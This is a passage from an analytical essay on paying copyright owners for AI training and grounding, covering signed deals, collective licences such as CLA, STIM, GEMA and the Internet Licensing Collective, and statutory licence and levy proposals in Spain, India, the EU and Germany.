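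Developers could also avoid copyrighted text. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) lists three collections of public-domain and openly licensed text, each containing hundreds of billions to trillions of words. These cover different subjects from the ordinary web, and Kandpal and Raffel say that researchers still need to work out how best to train useful models on them. The better such models become, the less a developer will lose by refusing to pay for other text. Cornell researchers have already shown that an image model can be trained on openly licensed pictures.

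### What developers have paid

Signed deals show the only prices that real buyers have accepted, but each deal covers several things at once. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that News Corp has a deal with Meta worth up to $50 million a year, which is close to the yearly value of its deal with OpenAI. Both deals give the buyer a large catalogue, new articles every day and protection from a lawsuit by one of the world's largest publishers. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the money pays for each.

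Some deals are mostly about one of these. Google pays Reddit $60 million a year, mainly for access to new posts, and Jia and Nagaraj note that there is no established way to value such access. Tobitt reports that Reach, which publishes the *Mirror* and the *Express*, will be paid according to how much Amazon's Nova model and Alexa assistant use its content. Payment by use suits grounding, since the system can record which articles it fetches.

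In other deals, AI companies are largely paying for legal safety. The Brazilian newspaper *Folha* settled its lawsuit against OpenAI by signing a commercial agreement. A price reached that way reflects the legal costs and risk that both sides avoided, as well as the value of the articles. The Anthropic settlement's roughly $3,100 a book is not a market price for training either. Google's first AI deals with publishers, in December 2025, avoid putting a price on content. Google describes them as extensions of its existing commercial partnerships and does not mention licensing.

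Kandpal and Raffel price training text by what it would cost to pay people to write it again. They assume that a writer types 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At that rate, a 70,000-word novel would cost $150 and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560. The encyclopaedia's publisher spent $32 million on the 15th edition before printing.

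A study of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024 estimated that paying people to write the training data would generally cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. For GPT-4, the ratio is about 300. For three of the ten organisations whose revenue the study examined, the data would have cost more than a year's revenue.

These figures measure the labour of writing a text, not its value to a developer. A long, repetitive document costs more to write than a short, useful one. Most authors also wrote for other reasons and often had other income from the work, so a developer would not need to cover the full cost to keep them writing. Kandpal and Raffel's estimate is best read as an argument about fairness, and as a warning that only the richest companies could train large models under a scheme based on the cost of writing.

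The price of a single book can't be applied to all training data either. HarperCollins's $5,000 works out at about 7 cents a word for a 70,000-word book. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, would cost about $800 billion at that rate and about $24 billion at Kandpal and Raffel's rate. Developers can afford $5,000 for some books because they pay nothing for most of their training data, including sources as useful as Wikipedia.

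## Voluntary collective licences for AI

Deals like HarperCollins's, worth $5,000 a book, benefit only authors whose publisher is big enough to negotiate with a developer. Collecting societies and new web-based collectives now sell AI companies licences that could also pay smaller sources. Owners choose whether to join, and a developer that believes it needs no permission can decline to buy. So far the known buyers are start-ups, companies that license material for their own staff, and Yahoo. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta do not appear to have bought any of these licences.

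### What the collecting societies offer

In Britain, the publishers' society PLS and the writers' society ALCS agreed in April 2025 that CLA should develop a licence for generative AI (ALPSP, *PLS and ALCS agree to development of pioneering CLA generative AI licence*, 2025). According to CLA's *AI Training Licensing for Businesses*, the licence covers the use of published text for training a model, fine-tuning an existing one on a smaller set of works, and grounding. CLA also offers licensees an indemnity, which covers them if someone else sues for infringement.

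Publishers who opt in choose which works to include and which of the three uses to allow (the law firm Wiggin, *AI and Publishing*). Licensees will get the text from an online store that CLA has built. PLS started asking publishers to opt in only in March 2026, when CLA was still in early talks with AI companies (Tobitt 2026, *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms*). CLA describes the licence as launched, but it has not published the fee or how it will be split between publishers and writers, and it has not named a licensee.

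Licences for AI use inside companies are further along, because they extend contracts that many companies already had. CLA's business licence has covered use in AI prompts since May 2025, but only with tools that do not train on what users type (Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright Licensing Agency updates licence terms to cover workplace generative AI use*). The Copyright Clearance Center, CLA's American counterpart, added similar rights to its annual licence in 2024. A drug company's chemists can use journal articles with an AI system at work, but the company cannot train a model for the public on those articles.

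In music, the Swedish society STIM launched a training licence in September 2025. Licensees pay an upfront fee and then a share of their revenue, and they must use software that tries to trace generated songs back to the works behind them. Songfox, a Swedish start-up, was the first to sign. GEMA published its terms a year earlier. It asks for 30 per cent of a provider's net income from generating music, with a minimum that depends on how much music the system produces, and a further share if someone later streams or broadcasts the results. GEMA sued OpenAI about two months after announcing these terms.

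| Licence | Permitted use | Fee | Known takers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLA generative AI licence | Training, fine-tuning and grounding on text from publishers that opt in | Not published | None named |
| CLA business licence | Prompts written by staff | Part of the company's copying licence | Companies that hold the licence |
| Copyright Clearance Center annual licence | AI use inside the company | Part of the annual licence | Companies that hold the licence |
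| STIM | Training music models | Upfront payment and a share of revenue | Songfox |
| GEMA | Training music models and using their output | 30 per cent of net income, with a minimum | No large developer known |

### Licence terms on websites

Websites have also begun to state their prices to crawlers. Really Simple Licensing (RSL), which appeared in September 2025, adds licence terms to a site's robots.txt file. A site can offer its pages for free or charge a fee for each visit, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *How Really Simple Licensing May Change Online Content Licensing*. According to Creative Commons, which publishes the best-known free licences, a site can also ask for attribution or for payment per inference (each time a model uses the page in an answer).

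Payments per visit and per answer can produce very different sums. Suppose a chatbot fetches an article once, keeps a copy and uses it in 10,000 answers. The publisher would earn one cent at a rate of one cent a visit, but $10 at a tenth of a cent an answer. The publisher can see the visit in its own records, while only the chatbot's operator can count the answers.

RSL also tries to separate search from AI. RSL Collective's *The RSL 1.0 Standard*, submitted as evidence to a House of Lords committee in January 2026, points out that robots.txt can only let a crawler in or shut it out. A publisher that blocks a search engine's crawler to keep its articles out of AI summaries may therefore disappear from ordinary search results too. RSL lets a publisher allow search but refuse AI search, or set different terms for commercial users, schools and particular countries.

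But a crawler can ignore these terms as easily as it can ignore robots.txt. Cloudflare and two similar companies, Akamai and Fastly, have agreed to check crawlers against the standard (Veseling 2026, *RSL’s AI-use compensation plan for news*). Cloudflare also introduced "pay per crawl" in July 2025. When a crawler requests a page, Cloudflare refuses and states the site's price. The crawler can repeat the request with an agreement to pay, and Cloudflare collects the money. This gives a small site a new outside option, provided Cloudflare recognises the crawler. The IAB Tech Lab, which sets technical standards for online advertising, has published another payment protocol (MarTech, *IAB proposes new payment rules for AI content access*).

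In a marketplace, each publisher decides which terms to accept, but a buyer can deal with many publishers through one system. Microsoft runs one and has started to bring in partners such as Yahoo, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft AI Licensing Content Framework Gives Publishers Revenue Stream*. The News/Media Alliance has negotiated a template contract under which Bria, an AI start-up, pays publishers according to how often their content contributes to its answers. Digiday, a trade publication, reports that Bria had already built a business on paying for data by training its image models on licensed stock pictures.

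### How Yahoo's payment reaches publishers

On 12 November 2026 the non-profit organisation behind RSL became the Internet Licensing Collective (ILC) and announced its first licensee, Yahoo Scout, a tool that answers questions from web sources. *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that more than 3,000 media brands and other content owners took part in the launch.

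Yahoo pays one blanket fee for the whole repertoire. Doug Leeds, a co-founder of the collective, would not reveal the amount, but said that the fee is a percentage of the licensee's revenue and that the percentage rises with revenue (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*).

The collective divides the money by use, weighting each use by how much of a publisher's content goes into an answer, whether the answer displays that content, and whether it credits the publisher. Deck (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*, quotes an example in which checking a fact against an article may earn less than displaying detailed election results and crediting the Associated Press.

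The collective's weights aren't public, but invented ones can illustrate their effect. Suppose displaying and crediting an article earns four points and checking a fact earns one. Suppose also that publishers share $90,000 for 180,000 points, or 50 cents a point.

| Publisher | Use in the month | Points | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional newspaper | 10,000 answers display and credit it | 40,000 | $20,000 |
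| Investigative site | 20,000 answers check a fact against it | 20,000 | $10,000 |
| All others | Various | 120,000 | $60,000 |

The newspaper earns twice as much as the investigative site from half as many answers. The rule makes sense as compensation for lost readers, since someone who has read the election results in Scout has little reason to visit the newspaper. It also roughly follows copyright, which does not protect facts, but the investigative site gets the lower rate for the facts it uncovers, which are often the most expensive part of its work. Yahoo pays a share of revenue, so the weights affect how the money is divided among publishers but not how much Yahoo pays.

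The Yahoo deal shows that the system can find a customer, but it is weak evidence that developers in general will pay. Yahoo is also a news publisher that helped to develop the RSL standard, and the collective it bought from already represented it in April.

Forecasts of the eventual revenue are much larger. Guaglione reports an estimate by Mather Economics, a publishing analytics firm, that collective licensing could bring publishers between 15 and 35 per cent of AI companies' revenue. The estimate is based on the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic and on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more data. This method comes closer to measuring the collective value of all text than to measuring what a developer would pay for one repertoire with gaps. In an April talk, John Boyden, who runs partnerships at RSL, put the opportunity at $100 billion and described most publishers' present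 compensation as "effectively zero".

### Why few developers have bought licences

The broadest survey of collecting societies is the Council of the European Union's *Policy questionnaire on the Challenges facing Collective Management Organizations* (2025). Twenty-four governments replied, and many included answers from their national societies. Licences for AI training were rare, and most served narrow purposes, such as completing a dead author's work with the rights owners' consent, although some societies had licensed press articles for training.

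The societies mostly blamed the developers. Developers often refused to negotiate because they believed the EU's text-and-data-mining exception already covered them. Some argued that European copyright did not apply to training done elsewhere, and others denied having used the works. Developers also kept their training data secret, so the societies could not check the denials or estimate what their repertoires had contributed. Some societies thought it was too late to negotiate because developers had already copied the works.

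Without that information, the societies had no agreed way to set a price. Some suggested a percentage of the provider's net revenue, such as 30 per cent, and others a flat fee. One proposed charging for the human-made music that AI output had replaced. That society knew of two regional television companies that broadcast their own AI-generated sound and could work out what they would otherwise have owed.

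This is largely the sellers' account, but it fits Keller's explanation that developers see little legal risk in training without a licence. The survey is also getting old, since replies were due in May 2025, before the launch of STIM's licence and the Munich judgment against OpenAI. In March 2026 the Publishers Association, the British book publishers' trade body, reported a licensing market "far beyond previous estimates" and expected the number of active publishers to nearly double by the end of the year (Lewis Silkin's *Copyright owners v AI developers* (2026)). The association part-owns PLS, so it has an interest in the result. Its figures also count publishers across the whole market, so they do not show that developers are buying collective licences.

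Copyright owners clearly want AI licences. IFRRO, the international federation of societies that license text and images, surveyed nearly 2,000 people for an October 2026 study with Rosati. More than half believed that AI licences would greatly improve their economic situation, and over 90 per cent agreed that generative AI had already reduced rightsholders' earnings (Albanese (2026), in *IFRRO Releases New Study on AI, Copyright Issues*). The survey measured expectations, and IFRRO has an interest in the findings because its members would sell the licences. ALCS's average payment of about £315 suggests more modest gains.

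### What a partial repertoire is worth to a developer

A voluntary licence covers only the works whose owners have joined, and the largest owners have the least reason to join. PLS designed its scheme for publishers too small to reach a deal alone, and Boyden tells RSL's members to negotiate directly if they can get a better price. A publisher can join RSL one month and leave the next, which makes recruitment easy and should help under competition law. It also means the collective cannot promise a buyer that the licence will still cover a particular newspaper next year.

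Repertoires are also divided between organisations. Some British magazines license their articles through another body, NLA Media Access, which is planning its own AI scheme. In music, GEMA and STIM represent songwriters and their publishers, while record companies usually control the recordings. A developer that trains on recordings therefore needs permission for both the song and the recording. The Council's survey found that producers of recordings often prefer to license individually.

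These gaps greatly reduce the legal protection that a licence gives. Suppose a developer has trained on 100,000 registered books. For 80,000 of them, it faces a one-in-ten chance of paying $30,000 each, an expected cost of $240 million. The other 20,000 come from small presses that seldom sue, so the chance is one in a hundred and the expected cost is $6 million. If only the small presses join the collective, its licence removes $6 million of the $246 million total.

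Signing could even increase the developer's risk from works outside the licence, because a working collective licence would strengthen their owners' claim to lost licence fees. If it raised those owners' chance of winning from 10 to 11 per cent, the developer's expected cost would rise by $24 million, four times what the licence had saved. CLA's indemnity would not solve this unless it also covered those works, which a society could hardly afford to promise.

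A licence gives more legal certainty to a developer that trains only on licensed and free material, since it has no other works to be sued over. This is probably why start-ups have signed first. Tom West, chief executive of PLS, expects legal certainty to attract the large developers too, because he thinks lawsuits are making licensing quicker than fighting. But a developer that has already trained on almost everything cannot get that certainty from a licence that covers only some of the works it used.

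Sag raises a more basic objection, that an organisation like ASCAP for language models could not base payments on use because nobody can trace answers back to works. He argues that it would pay the large owners that already have deals and almost nobody else, and would work more like a tax than a licence (Sag). Societies use surveys and samples to measure how much identifiable works are photocopied and broadcast, but nobody has an equivalent for training. A society could divide the money by word count or past sales, but that would be a policy choice about whom to support.

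### Whether the societies hold the rights they license

A society can license only the rights its members have given it. If a songwriter has transferred only her right of public performance, the society cannot license copying her songs for training. In the Council's survey, some larger societies had opted out of data mining on their members' behalf, while some smaller ones said they had no mandate for AI at all. One country's intellectual property office considered AI licensing a matter for owners and developers alone.

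Even a collecting society with a clear mandate may be charging for uses the law already allows without a licence. Viveca Still, a legal adviser at Finland's finance ministry, examines this problem in *Licensing works for AI* (2026), a study of the Nordic societies. She considers it clear that AI output containing protected content needs permission and that a use covered by an exception does not. She asks whether societies that extend their licences to exempt uses comply with the EU's 2014 directive on collective management.

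A blanket fee that counts all members' works equally could fail the directive's test that tariffs be reasonable, because a developer may already be free to mine the work of members who have not validly reserved their rights. Research organisations have a separate exception, from which owners cannot opt out, so a university might pay for mining that it could do without a licence.

Societies could fix much of this by opting out for every member. Many try to, usually with a notice in ordinary language on their own websites. Relying on such notices is risky because the Hamburg appeals court requires a reservation that machines can interpret. A notice on GEMA's site may also do little to protect a song that developers copy from somewhere else.

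### Whether grounding suits collectives better

Most of these difficulties are smaller for grounding, where a system retrieves sources to answer a question, because payments can be based on recorded use. A licence that covers only some works is also less risky for grounding, because the operator can avoid liability for the rest by fetching only licensed articles, whereas a developer that has trained a model on unlicensed books remains exposed even if it buys licences later.

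Publishers can also withhold new articles, and West expects developers to need collective licences as more sites block crawlers with Cloudflare's tools or similar ones from TollBit. He thinks demand will be strongest for specialist material spread across many small publishers, because licensing from each one separately is expensive. Deals are moving in the same direction. Rob Kelly, who tracks AI licensing, has logged 99 deals and finds that training features less and less in them (The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026)).

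Substitute sources still limit the collective's bargaining power. If half the outlets that covered an earthquake belong to the collective, a chatbot can answer from the other half. Publishers also have to trust Yahoo's system to record which articles Scout used. ILC would need the right to audit those records before its members could be sure of their shares.

West's third reason for optimism is that developers increasingly realise they cannot keep depriving the people who produce their material of income. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* similarly argues that publishers have more power than they use, because AI systems need a continuing supply of good human work. This is true of developers as a group, but a single developer that pays bears the whole cost while its rivals can use much of the resulting reporting, so each has a reason to wait for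 the others.

RSL's terms protect a publisher's place in Google's search results only if Google chooses to honour the distinction between search and AI summaries. If it does not, few publishers could risk withholding their pages, whether alone or through a collective.

Large publishers continue to sell licences separately. On 30 November 2026, less than three weeks after ILC's launch, Davies (2026) reported in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* that the magazine group had signed its own multi-year agreement.

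## Extended licences, compulsory licences and revenue levies for AI

A voluntary collective licence covers only the owners who join it, and a developer can decline to buy it. A law can solve the first problem by extending a collecting society's licence to owners who never joined. It can solve both with a compulsory licence, which owners cannot refuse, or with a levy on AI companies' revenue. Each of these options takes more of the decision away from the owner. By early December 2026, Spain had withdrawn its plan for an extended AI licence, India's compulsory licence was still a proposal, and the European Commission had just finished consulting on how to pay creators.

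### Licences that cover non-members

The Nordic countries wrote extended collective licensing into their copyright laws around 1960, mainly for broadcasters. A radio station could make an agreement with the society that represented most writers, but it had no practical way of finding the others before a programme aired. The law therefore extended the agreement to works of the same kind by non-members. The society had to treat non-members the same as members when it shared out the money, and in most cases non-members could opt out. Norway's National Library later used extended licensing to put nearly all Norwegian books published up to 2000 online for readers in Norway.

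The society and the user still negotiate the price, and either can walk away. A developer that thinks it needs no permission therefore has no more reason to sign than before, but it would get more for its money. The developer in the earlier example expects lawsuits over its training books to cost $246 million, $240 million of it over books from large publishers. A voluntary licence that only the small presses join would remove $6 million of that cost. An extended licence would remove all of it at first, because it covers everyone, but only $126 million if the large publishers then took out half of their books. If they took out all of them, it would remove $6 million, the same as the voluntary licence.

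In the United States, authors and publishers sought a similar arrangement through a court settlement. They had sued Google for scanning library books, and in 2008 the two sides proposed that Google pay $125 million and be allowed to sell access to out-of-print books, passing on 63 per cent of the revenue, unless an owner opted out. The settlement covered even owners who had never heard of the case. Judge Denny Chin rejected it in March 2011. He thought a lawsuit about scanning books and showing short extracts could not give Google permission to sell whole books in future, which he considered a question for Congress. He also objected that only Google would have been able to sell books whose owners nobody could find, and he suggested that the settlement cover only owners who opted in.

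The parties in the Google Books case never agreed on a revised settlement. In 2015 an appeals court confirmed that Google's scanning was fair use, and the authors who had continued the case received nothing. A licence that covers owners who have not come forward needs legislation. A collecting society can avoid the monopoly problem by offering the same licence to every developer. But owners who reject an imperfect scheme while the law is unsettled risk a later ruling that no payment was due.

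### Spain's draft and the double opt-out

Spain was the first EU country to try extended licensing for generative AI. The government published a draft royal decree in November 2024 and withdrew it two months later, after strong opposition from authors' organisations. However, Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* (2026), a two-part post on the publisher's copyright blog, notes that the collecting societies in the Council of the European Union's 2025 survey preferred extended licensing.

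Article 12 of the 2019 Copyright Directive lets a member state introduce extended licences where getting permission from each owner is "typically onerous and impractical", which describes AI training well. But national law cannot override the text-and-data-mining exception in Article 4, which already covers every work whose owner has not validly opted out. A national licence can therefore apply only to works with a valid opt-out.

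| What the owner has done | What a developer needs | What the owner receives |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No licence, because the exception applies | Nothing |
| Reserved her rights | The society's extended licence | A share of the society's fee |
| Reserved her rights and opted out of the licence | Her own permission | Whatever she can negotiate |

If a photographer reserved her rights because she wanted no AI company to use her pictures, the society could still license them until she objected a second time. Someone who would have welcomed a payment but did nothing would get none. The scheme would automatically include the people most likely to object to it.

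A national licence also applies only in its own country. A developer that copies works in several member states would need a licence in each, and one that trains in the United States might need none. Spain had no power to create an EU-wide licence or change Article 4. An EU-wide licence would remove the need for a separate licence in each member state, and if the EU legislature changed Article 4 at the same time, it could also remove the double opt-out.

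### Opting out of a finished model

The Spanish draft required developers to stop using a work within ten working days of the owner's opting out. It did not explain how this would work for models already on sale. A developer can easily delete a novel from its files, but the only sure way to remove it from a finished model is to train again without it. It would be more practical to apply the opt-out to the next model and keep paying the author while the old one remains in use, although she would then be paid for a use she had tried to stop.

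Deciding which uses the licence should cover is also hard. If it covers only copying for training, the developer can still be liable when its model reproduces a passage, as OpenAI was for the German lyrics. If it also covers output, it takes a much more valuable right from owners who never agreed to the licence. A developer that already has a contract with a publisher would pay twice for the same articles unless the society reduced its fee.

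### India's compulsory licence

A statutory licence avoids most of these problems by removing the opt-out. Under a related model, mandatory collective management, owners must act through a collecting society, which can still refuse a licence. PYMNTS's *EU Parliament Report Endorses Compulsory Copyright Licensing for AI Training* (2025) presented Peukert's case for a statutory licence almost as the Parliament's own view, but MEPs had not voted for one.

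India has the most developed government proposal. In December 2025 its Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade published a working paper in which a committee recommended a mandatory blanket licence for training on any work that a developer can lawfully access. Owners could not withhold their works. A single body would collect a share of revenue from the AI systems as royalties, and a government-appointed committee would set the rate. The scheme would largely address the Delhi court's concern about the cost of separate licences.

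Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented and asked for a data-mining exception with an opt-out, much like the EU's. Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons* approves of tying payment to revenue instead of charging at the moment of training, but objects that the money would go only to registered rightholders through collecting societies. Wikipedia and other openly governed projects would have no claim as projects. The government's second paper, on the copyright status of works made with AI, has stalled.

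Setting the rate would be harder than the proposal suggests. American judges set music rates by comparing them with other deals, and a compulsory licence would gradually remove that evidence. Once a developer pays a share of its revenue for everything, training on one more book costs it nothing, so it has no reason to sign a $5,000 contract for that book. It would still pay for access to paywalled archives, but those prices combine the value of access with the value of permission. The authority would have to rely on deals signed before the law took effect, most of which are confidential.

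The University of Southampton's *UoS Creative Sovereignty Policy Brief* recommends a compulsory licence for Britain, a trust to manage it, disclosure of training data and a public body to audit AI companies. Companies would have to accept these terms to sell AI in Britain. Unlike a rule about copying, this requirement would still apply to companies that train their models abroad.

### Whether the Berne Convention allows it

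Most countries belong to the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, which lets them allow copying without the author's permission only if it passes a three-step test. The copying must be confined to "certain special cases", must not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property includes a similar test. Courts in the EU also apply the test directly, because the 2001 copyright directive repeats it.

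The first condition is a problem for a licence that covers almost every text, picture and recording on the web. A WTO panel has interpreted "special cases" to mean clearly defined, narrow exceptions. But private-copying exceptions have survived even though they also cover enormous numbers of works. Wolters Kluwer therefore puts more weight on how precisely the law defines the permitted use than on how many works it affects. A licence "for AI" would probably fail, while one for copying works to train generative models might pass.

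Under the second condition, lawyers ask whether the exception takes over a use from which owners could expect income of "considerable economic or practical importance". The argument for the licence is that a single work's share of the revenue from a very large dataset is too small to count. This argument is persuasive for a forum post but less so for a book that its publisher could license to a developer for $5,000, and it weakens as more publishers sign such deals. The conflict would be much clearer if the licence also covered AI output, because the output can compete directly with the originals.

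Under the third condition, fair payment can make an otherwise unreasonable loss acceptable. Senftleben's *Wege zur KI-Grundvergütung für Kreative* (2026) compares the trend towards individual licences with the possible benefits of paying creators collectively. According to Wolters Kluwer, Senftleben thinks even a broad exception can pass if the compensation is adequate and owners can still opt out. A statutory licence removes the opt-out, so an author who objects to an AI company on political or moral grounds could not refuse the use of their work, and payment does not obviously compensate for that.

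A licence narrow enough to pass the test may be too narrow to protect developers, since they would still need separate permission for memorised passages. I don't think this rules out such a licence, though, because the outcome depends on how it is drafted, and no legislature has yet tried to draft one.

### What the European Parliament adopted

In 2025 Axel Voss, the German MEP in charge of the European Parliament's position on AI and copyright, proposed in a draft that AI companies pay a flat levy of 5 to 7 per cent of their turnover. The legal affairs committee dropped the idea and also rejected a global licence that would let companies train in return for a flat payment.

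The non-binding resolution that MEPs adopted on 10 March 2026 asks the Commission to encourage voluntary collective licences, sector by sector, and calls for full disclosure of training data. If a company did not comply, courts would presume that it had infringed copyright unless it could prove otherwise. The EU's Intellectual Property Office would manage opt-outs.

According to the European Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), the committee text behind the resolution, companies should list every protected work they use for training or grounding, and a company that loses a case should pay the owner's reasonable legal costs. These rules would raise the price of a licence by raising the expected cost of using works without one. Suppose an author would win €10,000 if she could prove that a developer had trained on her book, but has only a one in ten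 chance of proving it. The developer's expected cost is €1,000. If the developer instead had to prove that it had not used the book, and could do so only half the time, its expected cost would rise to €5,000. This would help only authors who have validly reserved their rights, because the data-mining exception would still cover the use of other authors' works.

### Open Future's fund

The French developer Mistral called for a European content levy in March 2026. Companies rarely ask for a charge on their own industry, but Mistral would probably gain from this one. Its American competitors would pay too, and a levy that replaced opt-outs would spare a smaller developer the work of finding and obeying millions of them.

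Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), published on 10 November, is the most detailed proposal for a revenue levy. Keller's organisation consulted Mistral and the German image-model developer Black Forest Labs, among others. A company that sold access in the EU to a model trained on publicly available content would pay a percentage of its EU revenue from that access into one European fund, wherever it had trained the model. Open Future does not propose a rate. Research is exempt, as is releasing a model under an open-source licence, until someone sells access to the model.

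In return, owners could no longer use Article 4 to reserve their rights in publicly available content. They could still keep a work out by putting it behind a paywall or another access control, and license it separately. Grounding would stay under the current rules, so a newspaper could still charge a chatbot's operator for fetching today's articles.

Most of the fund would go to creators and rightholders through collecting societies, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. A fixed share would go to libraries, archives, museums, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters. Under Open Future's June 2025 paper, *Beyond AI and copyright*, the money would also have supported publicly run AI systems.

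A levy on sales of model access would miss companies that build a model into a product and never sell access to it separately. A search engine that earns €5 billion from advertising beside AI-written answers, for example, would have no such sales to levy. Legislators would have to define a deemed revenue, for instance by multiplying the number of answers by the price outside customers pay for the same model. At a fifth of a cent for each of 50 billion answers, the deemed revenue would be €100 million, and a 1 per cent levy would raise €1 million. The amount raised depends heavily on the unit of measurement, which Open Future lists among its unsettled questions.

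The scheme would also encourage paywalls. A publisher that dislikes the terms can leave only by closing its site to the public, which would shrink the open web. The payments to open projects would offset this a little, but a commercial news publisher would compare its share of the fund with what it could charge for access.

Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), its October submission to the Commission, proposes a levy separate from copyright. The levy would finance a fund for the open information ecosystem, with "no remuneration right" for creators. Creators would have no individual claim on the money, which is a drawback for them, but the fund would not need to work out who owned which work. Creative Commons would keep the opt-out and support it with a common standard and an EU register. Because owners would lose no rights, the three-step test should not apply to this kind of levy.

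### Germany's charge on AI output

The German government prefers to charge for AI output. Its submission to the Commission, reported by the news agency dpa on 27 November 2026, would make providers pay when their systems generate content that competes with human work. *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output* (Cornelißen, 2026) traces the reasoning to a speech by the justice minister, Stefanie Hubig. A rights holder who sues over training usually has to find recognisable parts of their work in the output. The court may then apply foreign law. According to Hubig, a Munich court did so when GEMA sued the music generator Suno over training in the United States. A charge on content generated in the EU would avoid both problems.

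Collecting societies would distribute the money only to owners who let AI companies train on their works for free. Owners who object could still negotiate their own licences, as Universal Music and Warner Music have done with music generators, according to Schwarzkopp (2026), in *Bundesregierung will Suno & Co für generierte Musik zur Kasse bitten*. Owners would therefore keep a choice that Open Future's scheme would mostly remove.

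If the charge raises €200 million and the owners of half the works leave the scheme, the rest divide the same €200 million and receive twice as much each. Small owners would therefore have good reason to stay. But companies would pay the full charge and also buy licences from those who left, so they would offer less for those licences unless the law let them subtract the cost of the licences from the charge, as Australia's levy does.

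The German plan also needs a definition of competing content. An advertisement or illustration clearly competes with human work, but Cornelißen doubts whether computer code or a list of software tests would count. The government itself warned that new rules could make AI models more expensive or harder to get in Europe.

Robert Staats of VG Wort had outlined a charge on output a year earlier, and GEMA told the German parliament that the law should cover both training and output. Both societies have an interest in the plan because they would administer the money and deduct their costs from it. Josef Drexl of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition offers academic support. Drexl (2025) argued that creators should be paid for every use of AI, even when the output copies nothing, under the law of the country where the company sells the AI.

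*Remuneration for AI Training*, a study of journalists' income, proposes charging both the companies that supply generative AI and the media companies that use it, because journalists may receive little of the income from training licences. Under this plan, a newspaper that replaces reporters with AI would help pay for reporting elsewhere.

| Proposal | What a company pays for | Whether an owner can refuse | Who receives the money |
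|---|---|---|---|
| India | Training, as a share of revenue | No | Registered owners |
| Open Future | Selling access to a model in the EU | Only by restricting access to the work | Owners and creators, plus open and public institutions |
| Germany | Generating competing content in the EU | Yes, but then gets no share | Owners who allow free training |
| Creative Commons | A general levy | Yes, through an opt-out | A fund for open information |

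### What a levy would raise

The yield depends on how much AI companies earn in the EU. The table assumes €20 billion a year and divides the proceeds equally among one million works, roughly the scale of a scheme for books alone, and among 100 million, which is still a small part of the web.

| Rate | Raised each year | Per work, 1 million works | Per work, 100 million works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | €200 million | €200 | €2 |
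| 1.5% | €300 million | €300 | €3 |
| 5% | €1 billion | €1,000 | €10 |

Authors would get less than this. If 30 per cent of the proceeds of the 1 per cent levy went to libraries and other public institutions, the societies kept a tenth of the rest, and authors and publishers split the remainder equally, authors would receive €63 million. That is €63 for each of a million works, or 63 cents for each of 100 million. Identifying an author and sending the money would cost more than 63 cents, so a fund that covered the whole web would have to set a minimum payment or give grants.

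According to the Parliament's report, around 8 million people work in Europe's cultural and creative sector. If the levy were shared equally among them, each would receive €25 a year at 1 per cent and €125 at 5 per cent, before any costs. The 5 per cent levy would raise €1 billion, only about as much as all the private-copying levies in the world. If AI companies earned €100 billion in Europe, a 1 per cent levy would raise the same amount.

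Customers would probably pay some of the levy. On a €20 monthly subscription, a 1 per cent levy comes to 20 cents and 5 per cent to €1. Neither seems likely to drive many users away, but losing 5 per cent of revenue would matter to a developer with low prices and little profit. A revenue levy is easier for a new company than a fee due before training, because the company owes almost nothing until it has customers.

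### Consent

Many rightholders object that a levy replaces their right to refuse with a payment. The Initiative Urheberrecht, an alliance of German authors' and performers' organisations, told the German parliament that companies should need permission before they train on a work. It supports payment for AI output, but only in addition to this permission. It bases its argument on the constitutional protection of property, which includes the right to decide who may use or alter one's work. A legislature could also set the rate too low, and rightholders who could not refuse would have no way to ask for more.

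The reply is that most owners currently earn nothing from consenting to training. Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* examines a Dutch language model that uses licensed material and shares money with its suppliers. It describes this arrangement as a contractual levy whose base is too narrow to work. The large commercial developers have the revenue to make such a scheme worthwhile, but they would never join voluntarily, so only a law can include them.

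Drexl adds that authors often do not give consent themselves, because a publisher or record company usually holds the rights. Licensing does not by itself ensure that authors are properly paid, but a levy can reserve a share for them.

I find this reply convincing for small owners, whose right to refuse is nearly impossible to enforce.

It is much weaker for a large publisher that could sell its own licence, and it does not address the objection of an author who opposes AI training at any price. The German plan serves both better than Open Future's, if companies obey the opt-outs.

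The technology industry objects for a different reason. Germany's governing parties agreed in 2025 that authors should be paid where developing generative AI makes it necessary to use their works. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, replied that "No individual work in a Common Crawl snapshot was necessary; the aggregate was." One work adds little value, even though the works are valuable together. This is a good argument against paying for each work separately but a poor one against a levy, which charges for the aggregate.

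### The Commission's consultation

The Commission consulted on copyright in autumn 2026, aiming both to improve creators' pay and to make it easier for AI companies to use protected works. Open Future pointed out that these aims conflict, because stronger opt-outs make data harder to get and broader exceptions leave creators unpaid.

Member states pressed for a law while the Commission was still considering the replies. On 17 November, Euronews' *‘Time for action’* (2026) reported that Germany and ten other countries had asked the Commission to propose one. By the meeting of culture ministers three days later, Germany had 14 supporters, including France, Spain and the Netherlands, according to Schlinger's *GESAC und Holzmüller werten EU-Rats-Vorstoß als „wichtiges Signal“ in Sachen KI-Regulierung* (2026). Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026) counted 13 countries on 3 December and said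 they wanted to make AI companies pay creators.

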